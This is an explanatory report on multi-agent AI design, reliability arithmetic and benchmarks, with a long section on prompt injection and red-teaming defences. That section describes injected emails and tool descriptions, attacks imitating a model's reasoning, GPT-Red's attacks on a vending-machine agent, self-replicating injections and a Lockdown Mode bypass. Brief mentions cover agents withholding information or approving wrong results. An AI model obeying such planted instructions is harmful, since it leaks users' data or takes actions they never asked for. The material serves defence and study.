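OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to divide work among subagents that run in parallel, but it tells developers that the model may delegate less often than they want. It suggests a prompt that encourages the root agent and every subagent to delegate whenever this could save time or improve quality.

That prompt could create too many agents in a tree with no fixed depth. OpenAI's guide to Codex warns that broad instructions to delegate can lead to repeated rounds of new agents, which is why Codex normally allows only one level. If the root agent creates three subagents, each of these creates three more, and each of those does the same, the run has 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 subagents. A limit of three active at once would spread their work over a longer time, but it wouldn't reduce the number of tokens they use. Developers also can't use the API's usual setting for capping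 tool calls, because it doesn't work in this mode.

For the pump firm, a narrower instruction makes more sense, such as "Create one subagent per offer, and do not let subagents create others." OpenAI also suggests wording for developers who want no subagents unless the user asks for them. Such instructions influence the model, but it may not follow them. An application that needs a firm limit can count the `spawn_agent` actions in the output and refuse to continue the run after a certain number.

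### Dots and a team of 10,000

Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, often act as root agents for other agents. OpenAI announced them at DevDay, its annual developer event. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presented them as competition for Meta, and *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) compared them to existing persistent agents, including OpenClaw and Muse.

OpenAI also says that persistence and teams of agents are not new. At launch, dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, a model developers could already use. The differences are in the system around the model. Each dot has a cloud computer and its own browser, and can follow up through ChatGPT, text messages, email or Slack. It can handle recurring work and keeps context from one request to the next.

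Dots also have a *time budget*, a new setting that guides how long they work. It is combined with a level of reasoning effort, which is not enough on its own because an agent that has emailed a supplier may need to wait until the next morning. To study such long tasks, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a deadline, a simulated clock and a way to wait.

At the pump firm, a dot could check the stock of seals every Monday. If stock ran low, it could ask both suppliers for offers and create a subagent to read each reply. The employee might first hear about this when a draft order arrived in Slack. This would save work, but the employee would no longer be present when the dot chose what to investigate or which subagents to create. OpenAI therefore wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots.

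OpenAI has run far larger teams for research. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents working at once took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce unlimited speeds. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Work on this problem took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly one message per 48,000 tokens.

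## When more calls and more agents help, and when errors multiply

Extra model calls make a system more reliable when only one has to succeed, as when a programmer needs a single bug fix that passes the tests. They make it less reliable when every call has to be right, as in an order for shaft seals that goes wrong if the part number, stock level, delivery time or price is wrong. Each extra agent that handles these details can introduce another mistake.

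### Chains and checkers

If a task has *n* steps, each step is right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the result, the task succeeds with probability *p*^*n*:

| Chance that each step is right | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right therefore completes only 36% of 20-step tasks. To complete 90% of them, it would have to get 99.5% of its steps right.

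A checker helps a great deal. If it catches a share *c* of the wrong steps, and the agent gets one retry each time, a step ends up right with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *p*.

With *p* at 95% and *c* at 90%, this is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.99275, and 20 such steps succeed 86% of the time. This assumes that the checker never rejects good work. If it also rejects one correct step in ten, and the system accepts every retry unchecked, the figure falls to 79%, because each needless retry can introduce a mistake. Retries also need a limit. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in working products, including runaway loops and agents that retried without end.

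Real tasks can go better or worse than the formula predicts. An agent can recover from some mistakes, for instance when an error message prompts it to look up a part number again. But a mistake can also spoil the steps after it. If the assistant reads Birch's three weeks as three days, the date when the seals run out no longer seems to matter, and the assistant chooses the wrong supplier even though its arithmetic is correct.

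### Repeated attempts

When one success is enough and a perfect checker can recognise it, *k* independent attempts, each with probability *p* of success, succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. This formula gives the earlier figure of 83% for five attempts at a problem the model solves 30% of the time.

Few checkers are perfect. Suppose the system keeps trying until an answer passes, and the checker passes every right answer but also a share *e* of the wrong ones. The accepted answer is then right with probability

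*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *e*).

For the same problem, if the checker lets through 10% of wrong answers, 81% of the answers that pass are correct, and further attempts can't raise that share. For a problem that the model solves only 1% of the time, the share is 9%. Repeated sampling is therefore most useful where checking is exact, as with a formal proof or a program with thorough tests.

Attempts by the same model are also far from independent. On SRE-Bench, where models have to work out how a program functions without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If attempts were independent and had the same chance of success on every task, four would have solved 96%. Sol's two scores are consistent with it solving 69% of the tasks about four times out of five and never solving the rest. In that case, a fifth attempt would add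 almost nothing. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so the extra attempts removed 93% of its failures, compared with only 29% of Sol's.

One reason is that all the attempts use the same weights, so they have the same gaps in knowledge. Random sampling changes the wording and sometimes the method, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. The attempts usually have the same context as well. If the stock record includes 40 seals that failed inspection, three agents that read it will all calculate a ten-day supply. Their agreement doesn't show that the figure is right, and a call to the stockroom would be more useful than a fourth agent.

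Reviewers have the same problem. Two independent reviewers that each catch 90% of errors would together miss 1%. But if both are the same model, and the second catches only a fifth of the errors the first missed, they would together miss 8%.

Discussion between agents can reduce their independence further. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

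### When more votes make things worse

Without a checker, a system can ask the model the same question many times and take the most common answer, as Google did with 32 answers from Gemini. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, tested this method with GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions. On several question sets, accuracy rose with the first extra calls and then fell with more.

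More votes make the model's most likely answer more certain to win, whether or not it is right. One of the tests used 500 claims that the model had to label as supported, refuted, disputed or lacking evidence. On one claim, a single call gave the right label 67% of the time, so a large vote would nearly always be right. On another, a single call gave the right label 34% of the time and one particular wrong label 56% of the time, so a large vote would nearly always be wrong. More calls would help even on this second claim if a perfect checker picked the answer, since at least one of five independent attempts would be right 87% of the time.

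A mixture of easy and hard questions produces the rise and fall. Suppose a yes-or-no test has 60% easy questions, which the model gets right 85% of the time, and 40% hard ones, which it gets right 40% of the time:

| Votes per question | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.0% | 70.4% | 71.1% | 70.9% | 63% |

The easy questions improve quickly and soon have little left to gain, while the hard ones keep getting worse. With unlimited votes, accuracy falls to 60%, the share of easy questions. Chen and colleagues derived a formula for the best number of votes in a case like this. If *α* is the share of easy questions and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of a right answer on easy and hard ones, it is

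*K** = 2 ln[*α*(2*p*₁ − 1) / ((1 − *α*)(1 − 2*p*₂))] / ln[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))].

Here it gives 5.2, which rounds to five votes. The researchers also had the model discard answers it judged wrong before the vote, but accuracy still sometimes fell as they added calls. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and current models would answer many of these questions easily, but the arithmetic still applies to any question where a model's most common answer is wrong.

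### One agent against a team

The members of a team do different parts of the work and exchange messages, so the mathematics of voting isn't enough to determine whether a team is better than one agent. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget the same for both. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and GPT-5 was the strongest from OpenAI.

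They tested four kinds of team. In a *centralised* team, one agent directs the others, as OpenAI's root agent does. In a *decentralised* team, the agents debate as equals, and a *hybrid* team combines both methods. In an *independent* team, the agents never communicate, and the system simply joins their answers together. The average success rates of single agents and centralised teams were:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team |
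|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read company filings while another follows the news and a third studies operations. Crafting in Minecraft is harder to divide, because every move changes which materials are left. A single agent could make a wall in three turns: looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages. Teams of agents working independently did even worse at planning, with a success rate of 17.0%.

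Debate did slightly better than a single agent on web research (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%). Across all benchmarks and kinds of team, the average change from using a team was −0.3%, with gains of up to 81% and losses of up to 70%.

Kim and colleagues concluded that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This is plausible, because a strong agent leaves fewer errors to correct, while a team still has to coordinate. The threshold also gave the right prediction for 15 of 16 pairs of models and benchmarks in software and command-line work, though the two benchmarks had only 20 tasks each. But the statistical term that measures this effect directly was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing many factors at once, or for having only six benchmarks. The 45% figure is a rough guide, and may not apply to models much stronger than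 GPT-5.

The study also reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused during a run, not of how many more tasks failed. By the study's own count, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

Coordination also takes time. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns of reasoning, compared with 27.7 for a centralised team. The researchers' fitted curve predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, although they tested no team of that size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight, but this doesn't show whether teams of that size built the best applications.

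OpenAI's team of 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but this doesn't necessarily contradict such limits, because the team spent far less of its effort on coordination than agents did in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. OpenAI's agents exchanged about one message per 48,000 tokens, ten times the average length of an entire attempt at a task in those experiments (4,800 tokens).

### Is it the team or the extra tokens?

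Teams of agents often use more tokens than a single agent, so they can score higher without being better organised. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave both the same limit on reasoning tokens. They tested versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini on questions that required combining several facts. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8%, and the best of five team designs, a debate, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the gap almost disappeared, at 42.6% for the single agent and 42.3% for the best team. Teams did better with only 100 tokens, but the models hardly reasoned with so few.

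Tran and Kiela also gave a theoretical reason to expect this. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* the full context of a single agent, and *M* the messages that a team produces from that context. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of two offers can omit a minimum order, but it can't contain more information about the offers than the offers themselves.

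But the inequality describes an ideal reader, and a real model may use a long context badly. When the researchers replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, a team of agents working in sequence did better than the single agent, but the single agent stayed ahead when they only added irrelevant sentences. The argument also assumes that everything in the messages was already in the single agent's context. Subagents that search the web can find documents that a single agent would not have had time to read. None of the models in these tests had tools, so the results are weak evidence about such teams.

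The reasoning texts showed how each method failed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The single agent tended to consider too few possibilities. The team considered about twice as many but often drifted away from the question. In 23 of those 124 questions, the team wrote the right answer in its reasoning but didn't give it in the final response.

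### How teams fail

Success rates alone do not explain what went wrong inside a team. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven popular systems with the help of six expert annotators. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* gives the shares from an early set of more than 200 recorded runs:

- Specification problems accounted for 42%. They include agents that ignore their instructions or repeat steps they have already finished.
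- Misalignment between agents accounted for 37%. An agent may withhold information, ignore what another agent reported, or carry on with an unclear task instead of asking about it.
- Verification problems accounted for 21%. An agent may stop too early or approve a wrong result.

The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* expanded the collection to more than 1,600 annotated runs. If the shares of each type of failure in the earlier, smaller collection are typical, a better reviewer would directly address only about a fifth of failures, while clearer tasks and better reports between agents would address more.

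The mix varies between systems. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to runs of its own agents and found rates of 15.7% for repeated steps and 0.8% for withheld information. A company should therefore read its own logs before deciding what to fix.

Agents that work for different people can fail in other ways. If the pump firm's purchasing agent negotiated with a sales agent at Alder, each would have information the other could not see. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied such teams and found failures that have no counterpart in Cemri and colleagues' list. In one, an agent never discovers that another agent has an ability it needs.

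### Which agent caused it?

Fixing a team of agents requires finding the step that went wrong, which is harder than noticing a bad result. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined a *decisive error* as a mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several, they attribute the failure to the earliest.

In the earlier case, a subagent leaves Alder's minimum order of 500 out of its report. If the root agent then drafts an order for 400, the decisive error is the subagent's, because correcting its report would have prevented the failure. The root agent could also have asked about a minimum, but only after the subagent's error. The rule attributes every failure to a single agent, which makes scoring easier but can draw attention away from a second fault that also needs fixing.

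The researchers collected failures from 127 systems, most of them running on GPT-4o. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failures, or about 27 minutes on each, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then asked models to find the faults by reading the whole log at once, by going through it step by step, or by repeatedly splitting it in half and choosing the half that contained the error. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the exact step was right 14.2% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a company relying on these methods at this accuracy would often correct the wrong agent.

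*MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for teams of agents, found that failed runs often finish without an error message and that models used as judges give different causes for the failures. Failures are even harder to diagnose when logs are incomplete, as with OpenAI's Responses API, which encrypts messages between agents.

### One model, two scores

The software around a model can affect its score as much as the choice of model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Its standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. A second harness, the provider adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations,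 as OpenAI's own products do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total costs, which come to the following when costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
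| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored higher with the provider adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. Effort made a large difference only when Astra had to work out the game again from its notes.

OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

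Comparisons between models are misleading when the harnesses differ. OpenAI's launch table for Astra lists its score of 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, Astra used OpenAI's own settings. Sol's score is the one OpenAI had cited in July as puzzlingly low, before it changed the settings. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is still far above 7.8%, but part of the gap in the table comes from the harness.

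Astra's score with the provider adapter is more useful to someone choosing a coding assistant, because the product will also keep the model's reasoning. Its score with the standard harness is better for comparing companies under equal conditions, although that harness puts a model at a disadvantage if it was trained to rely on its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them.

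### When to keep it simple

A single agent has fewer steps that can fail, loses no information in messages to other agents and leaves only one log to read. Better models strengthen the case for a single agent because they handle long contexts more reliably, and keeping each context short is a common reason for using subagents. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of finding passages in contexts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% with up to a million, compared with 91.5% and 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With Astra, two supplier offers totaling 30,000 tokens are too short to justify splitting the work among subagents.

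A more elaborate system is most worthwhile when the work is too large for one agent to do in the time available, or when a reliable test can pick out the best of many attempts. Examples include checking 200 supplier records, searching for a proof and researching a company from several angles. On the financial benchmark, centralised teams of OpenAI models scored 79% and single agents scored 46.5%, a difference that could easily justify the extra cost.

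Using cheap subagents to save money may make such a team perform worse. On one web research benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams did better with strong subagents and a weak director than the other way round. In a further small test, mixed centralised teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams that used only the stronger model.

OpenAI also recommends a single agent for tasks that fit into one short run, and warns that subagents may add little when one slow outside operation takes up most of the time. If Alder's website takes ten minutes to return a delivery date, using four agents won't shorten the wait.

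For the seal order, it is better to have one agent read both offers and check the stock, and to use ordinary code to check the draft's price, quantity and minimum order against the offer. If two subagents each wrote a correct report 95% of the time, both reports would be correct about 90% of the time, and the root agent could still misread them. With 40 long offers instead of two, subagents could save enough time to justify that risk, especially if the same code checked every report against its offer.

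## Instructions hidden in what tools return

The errors described so far are accidental, but an outsider can also cause one on purpose. Suppose someone at Birch adds a line to the offer for shaft seals, asking any AI assistant that reads it to send Alder's offer to an outside address. The assistant has to read the email to compare prices, so it will also read that request and may follow it. This is called *prompt injection*, which means putting instructions in content that a model will read in order to redirect the model.

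### One stream of text

Once the assistant has found the two offers, its context contains, in sequence, the standing instructions, the tool definitions, the employee's request, the model's search call and the text of both emails. Markers show where each part begins and where it came from, but they are tokens too, and the model computes its next output from the whole sequence. Nothing outside the model stops a sentence in Birch's email from influencing the next tool call the way the employee's request does.

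In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) recalls coining the term "prompt injection" and naming it after SQL injection. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a web form, and a badly written program passes them to the database, which runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no separate input for text that it should only read.

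Telling the model to ignore every instruction in an email wouldn't work either, because some instructions are legitimate. Alder's offer may ask customers to quote a reference number, and the assistant would be wrong to leave it out. The model has to judge whether the employee would want it to follow each instruction, and an attacker can try to mislead it.

In a *direct* injection, the user attacks by typing a message meant to override the developer's rules. In an *indirect* one, someone else puts the instruction in an email, web page or file, and the user is usually the victim. Both differ from a jailbreak, which tries to get a model to produce forbidden content, such as help with making a weapon.

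### What an attacker needs

Reading a hostile email does no damage by itself. Willison argues that data theft requires three things: content an outsider can write, access to private data, and a way to send data out. The pump firm's assistant has all three, since suppliers can email it, it can read the whole mailbox through its Gmail connection, and it can send mail.

It is easy to overlook the ways data can leave a system. A web address can contain data, so an assistant that opens a link or loads an image from an attacker's site can leak a price by including it in the address. A single connector may also supply all three conditions. Willison's example is the official MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The server could read strangers' comments, open private projects and publish changes.

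An attacker who wants to cause damage rather than steal data needs only an agent that reads untrusted content and can take harmful actions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls a way to influence the agent a *source*, and a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context a *sink*. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates such an attack on the company's Atlas browser. An automated attacker planted a malicious email in a test user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it found the email and sent a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive instead.

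Removing one of the three conditions prevents theft, but the pump firm would lose something each time:

| What the firm removes | How | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The assistant reads only internal documents | It can't read suppliers' offers |
| Private data | The assistant gets a separate mailbox with only the current offers | It can't compare them with past contracts |
| A way out | The assistant can't send mail, open links or search the web | The employee has to send every reply and place the order |

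A separate mailbox is probably the easiest of these options for comparing two offers. It would still contain Alder's price, which Birch might want, but not the rest of the employee's mail.

### Instructions in a tool's description

Tool poisoning puts an attacker's instructions in a tool's description. It can be worse than a hostile email because the description can enter the context before the model calls any tool, so a currency converter's description could affect a task unrelated to currencies. OpenAI also puts function definitions in the system message, alongside the developer's rules, so a poisoned description may appear to have more authority than an email.

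A company that connects a server from outside OpenAI's plugin directory has to read the tool descriptions itself, and again after each update. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers to be careful with MCP tool calls for similar reasons. Tool search slightly reduces the exposure because the full description of an unused tool may never enter the model's context.

### Attacks on ChatGPT since 2023

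Willison lists data theft attacks on ChatGPT from April 2023, on its plugins from May 2023, and on Operator from February 2025. Early attacks were often crude. For example, someone could add a command for AI agents to a Wikipedia article, and models not trained to resist this would often obey. Companies usually responded by blocking the route by which the data left, which stopped that attack but did not make the model harder to fool.

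By 2025, attacks looked more like the scams criminals use on people. Outside researchers showed OpenAI an email that read like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. Among ordinary tasks, it included a request for an employee's name and address, and a claim that the reader's AI assistant had permission to submit them to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked half the time when the researchers' test user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about the process for new employees. The user's request was so broad that looking up an employee's details seemed to be part of the job. OpenAI advises users to give agents specific tasks and to leave them logged out of sites the task doesn't need.

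In a case from March 2026, the security company Check Point found a hidden way to get data out of the environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI has since closed it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the model treated this environment as unable to send data directly to the outside, so it did not resist the transfer or ask the user for confirmation, and ChatGPT showed no warning. Training a model to refuse suspicious transfers can't prevent leaks like this one, because the model doesn't recognise that a transfer is taking place.

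### Training the model to resist

OpenAI trains its models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking of the sources of instructions in the context. The system message ranks highest, followed by developer messages, user messages, and text returned by tools. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked source.

In one kind of training task, a high-ranking message contains a secret PIN and an instruction not to reveal it. An attacker then tries to get the PIN by writing a lower-ranking message. A program checks whether the PIN appears in the model's output, and reinforcement learning strengthens the behaviour that kept it secret.

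The ranking helps only if the model keeps track of who wrote what. An early version of OpenAI's automated attacker got around the ranking by writing text that imitated the model's private reasoning. The model then continued as if it had already considered the matter and decided to comply. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

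Most of that improvement came from training against attacks written by another model. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI trained an attacker and a varied group of defenders together. One round works as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack (such as the body of an email) and a goal (such as leaking simulated private data).
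2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises the attack.
3. GPT-Red submits a final version. An invalid attack, for instance one that changes something a real attacker couldn't reach, earns nothing.
4. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender does what the attack wanted. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and completing the user's task.
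6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Rewarding the agent for completing its task matters because it could otherwise avoid hostile emails by refusing to open any email. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 became more robust without losing general ability or refusing more legitimate requests. If so, the main drawback of this defence is the computing power it requires. Training GPT-Red took about as much as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent main models.

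When the researchers trained an attacker against only one defender, it often settled on a narrow type of attack, but it learned to look for each defender's weaknesses when trained against several.

On a copy of a public contest, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers had managed 13%. It also attacked a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that takes orders over Slack. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

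The training has gaps, however. GPT-Red can edit one tool result or a few unimportant files, but not the tools themselves, so its attacks don't include instructions hidden in tool descriptions. It has also been trained less on images and on attacks spread over several messages.

### Limiting what an injected instruction can do

Some companies sell filters that read incoming content and try to block injections before the model sees them. OpenAI argues that these filters usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie and the filter often lacks the necessary context. For example, a real personnel department could have written everything in the email about a restructuring.

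OpenAI therefore also limits what a deceived model can do. It compares the model to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the company caps refunds in software instead of relying on the worker never to believe a lie. In ChatGPT, a mechanism called Safe Url checks whether the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, for example by opening a web address that contains it. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the model to try another way. A false alarm interrupts the user or makes the model abandon a harmless link.

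*Lockdown Mode* is much stricter. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, it limits or turns off live web access, images in responses, Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connectors, file downloads and other features. The assistant could still compare two offers that the pump firm's employee pasted in, but it could no longer fetch them from the mailbox. OpenAI offered the mode first to large organisations and, from June 2026, to personal accounts. Willison (2026) pointed out that its existence implies that ordinary ChatGPT does not robustly protect against a determined data thief. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, said it was not meant for everyone and that the loss of function was worthwhile for people at higher risk.

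Check Point found a flaw in ChatGPT that attackers could exploit even in Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT isolates the web pages it writes and displays so that their code can't contact outside sites without the user's consent, but a page could open a pop-up window that escaped this isolation. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains that an attacker could use a crafted prompt, a malicious custom GPT or a shared chat to steal messages this way. In the desktop app, the attack could work without a click from the user. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September.

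Developers can go further by keeping untrusted text away from any model that can act. At the pump firm, one model with no tools could read each offer and return only the price, delivery time and minimum order as numbers. The firm's software would check the format and pass the numbers to a second model, which could draft the order but would never read the emails. A hostile sentence couldn't reach the second model because the fields accept only numbers. It could still make the first model return a false price, which would distort the comparison of offers but wouldn't let an attacker steal the firm's emails.

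This design loses any information the firm hasn't made a field for. If Alder writes that the seals are unsuitable for hot water, the second model won't receive that information. The firm could add a comments field, but that would again let through free text and any instructions in it. Someone also has to build designs like this, so, as Willison notes, they don't help people who simply combine ready-made tools.

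### What the tests found

OpenAI measures indirect injection with attacks from GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of them and GPT-6 Astra on 0.21%, an 18-fold drop. Both models did better against GPT-Red's direct injections. Sol failed on 0.05% of those in OpenAI's July results, and Astra failed on 0.01% in the September test. This may be because a direct attack usually contradicts a clear rule from the developer, whereas an indirect one is mixed in with material the model needs for its task.

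Cheaper models do not necessarily share the improvement. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports a score for Sol much closer to its predecessor's than to Astra's. A firm that uses Sol to save money would accept about 14 times Astra's failure rate on this test.

The result also depends heavily on who chose the attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks from the 2025 contest, after OpenAI corrected one grading error. But Wallace and colleagues, who describe robustness as "far from solved", also tested it on difficult attacks and kinds of tasks that they had kept out of its training. In those tests, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

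OpenAI trained Astra against attackers similar to the one in its own test, so an outside test is useful. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, used 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, these figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt. This is a good improvement, but by a factor of 3.5, compared with 18 in OpenAI's test. Part of the improvement may come from safeguards outside the model, which were on for Astra.

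### How a small rate grows

The earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, also gives the chance that at least one of *n* hostile emails succeeds, if each has an independent chance *q*. With the failure rates from OpenAI's test, the results are:

| Model | 1 attack | 10 attacks | 100 attacks | 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (3.77%) | 3.8% | 32% | 98% | over 99.9% |
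| GPT-6 Sol (2.87%) | 2.9% | 25% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra (0.21%) | 0.2% | 2% | 19% | 88% |

Willison says that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. An attacker can send emails for almost nothing and keep changing them until one works.

The table overstates the danger if the same few weaknesses account for most of the successes. VentureBeat reported that, without safeguards, attacks on an Anthropic model from February 2026 succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6% after eight, so the additional attempts helped the attacker far less than the formula predicts. With safeguards, the success rate within 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

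Astra's 8.5% attack success rate within 15 attempts in the Gray Swan test is ambiguous in the same way. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 45% of the time. If 8.5% of scenarios had a weakness that any attacker would find and the rest had none, the rate would still be 8.5% after 100 attempts. The actual rate for 100 attempts is probably between those two figures.

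An attack is easier if the attacker doesn't care who falls for it. If one email reaches a million assistants and has a 0.21% chance of succeeding against each, it will work on 2,100 of them on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. OpenAI has also found attacks that can spread by themselves. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes simulations in which agents copied a hostile instruction into their own emails and files. The copies would come from a colleague's address, which another agent might have more reason to trust. OpenAI observed no effects outside the simulations.

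### What zero successes can rule out

Dots read new mail without waiting for a request, so OpenAI tested them separately. In one test, a dot received 500 emails in each of 100 runs, and 166 of the 500 were attacks by an internal version of GPT-Red. In another, the attacker kept revising a single email in response to what the dot did. It started 100 such chains of revisions and made 2,638 valid attempts in total. No attack succeeded in either test.

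Zero successes don't mean that the true rate is zero. If it is *q*, then *n* independent trials produce no success with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, which is approximately

*q* = 3 / *n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The difficult part is deciding how many independent trials there were:

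| What counts as one trial | Number of trials | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Each attack email in the bulk test | 16,600 | 0.018% per email |
| Each run of the bulk test | 100 | 3% per run |
| Each attempt in the revision test | 2,638 | 0.11% per attempt |
| Each chain in the revision test | 100 | 3% per chain |

The emails in one run were not independent, because a dot that had already noticed several attacks might be more suspicious of the next, especially when a third of its mail was hostile. In the revision test, each attempt started with a fresh context, but each email was a revision of the last, so a poor initial idea could spoil a whole chain. A cautious upper bound on the attack success rate is therefore 3% per run or chain. The results are encouraging, but they can't rule out 30 successes among 1,000 dots that each faced a similar number of attacks.

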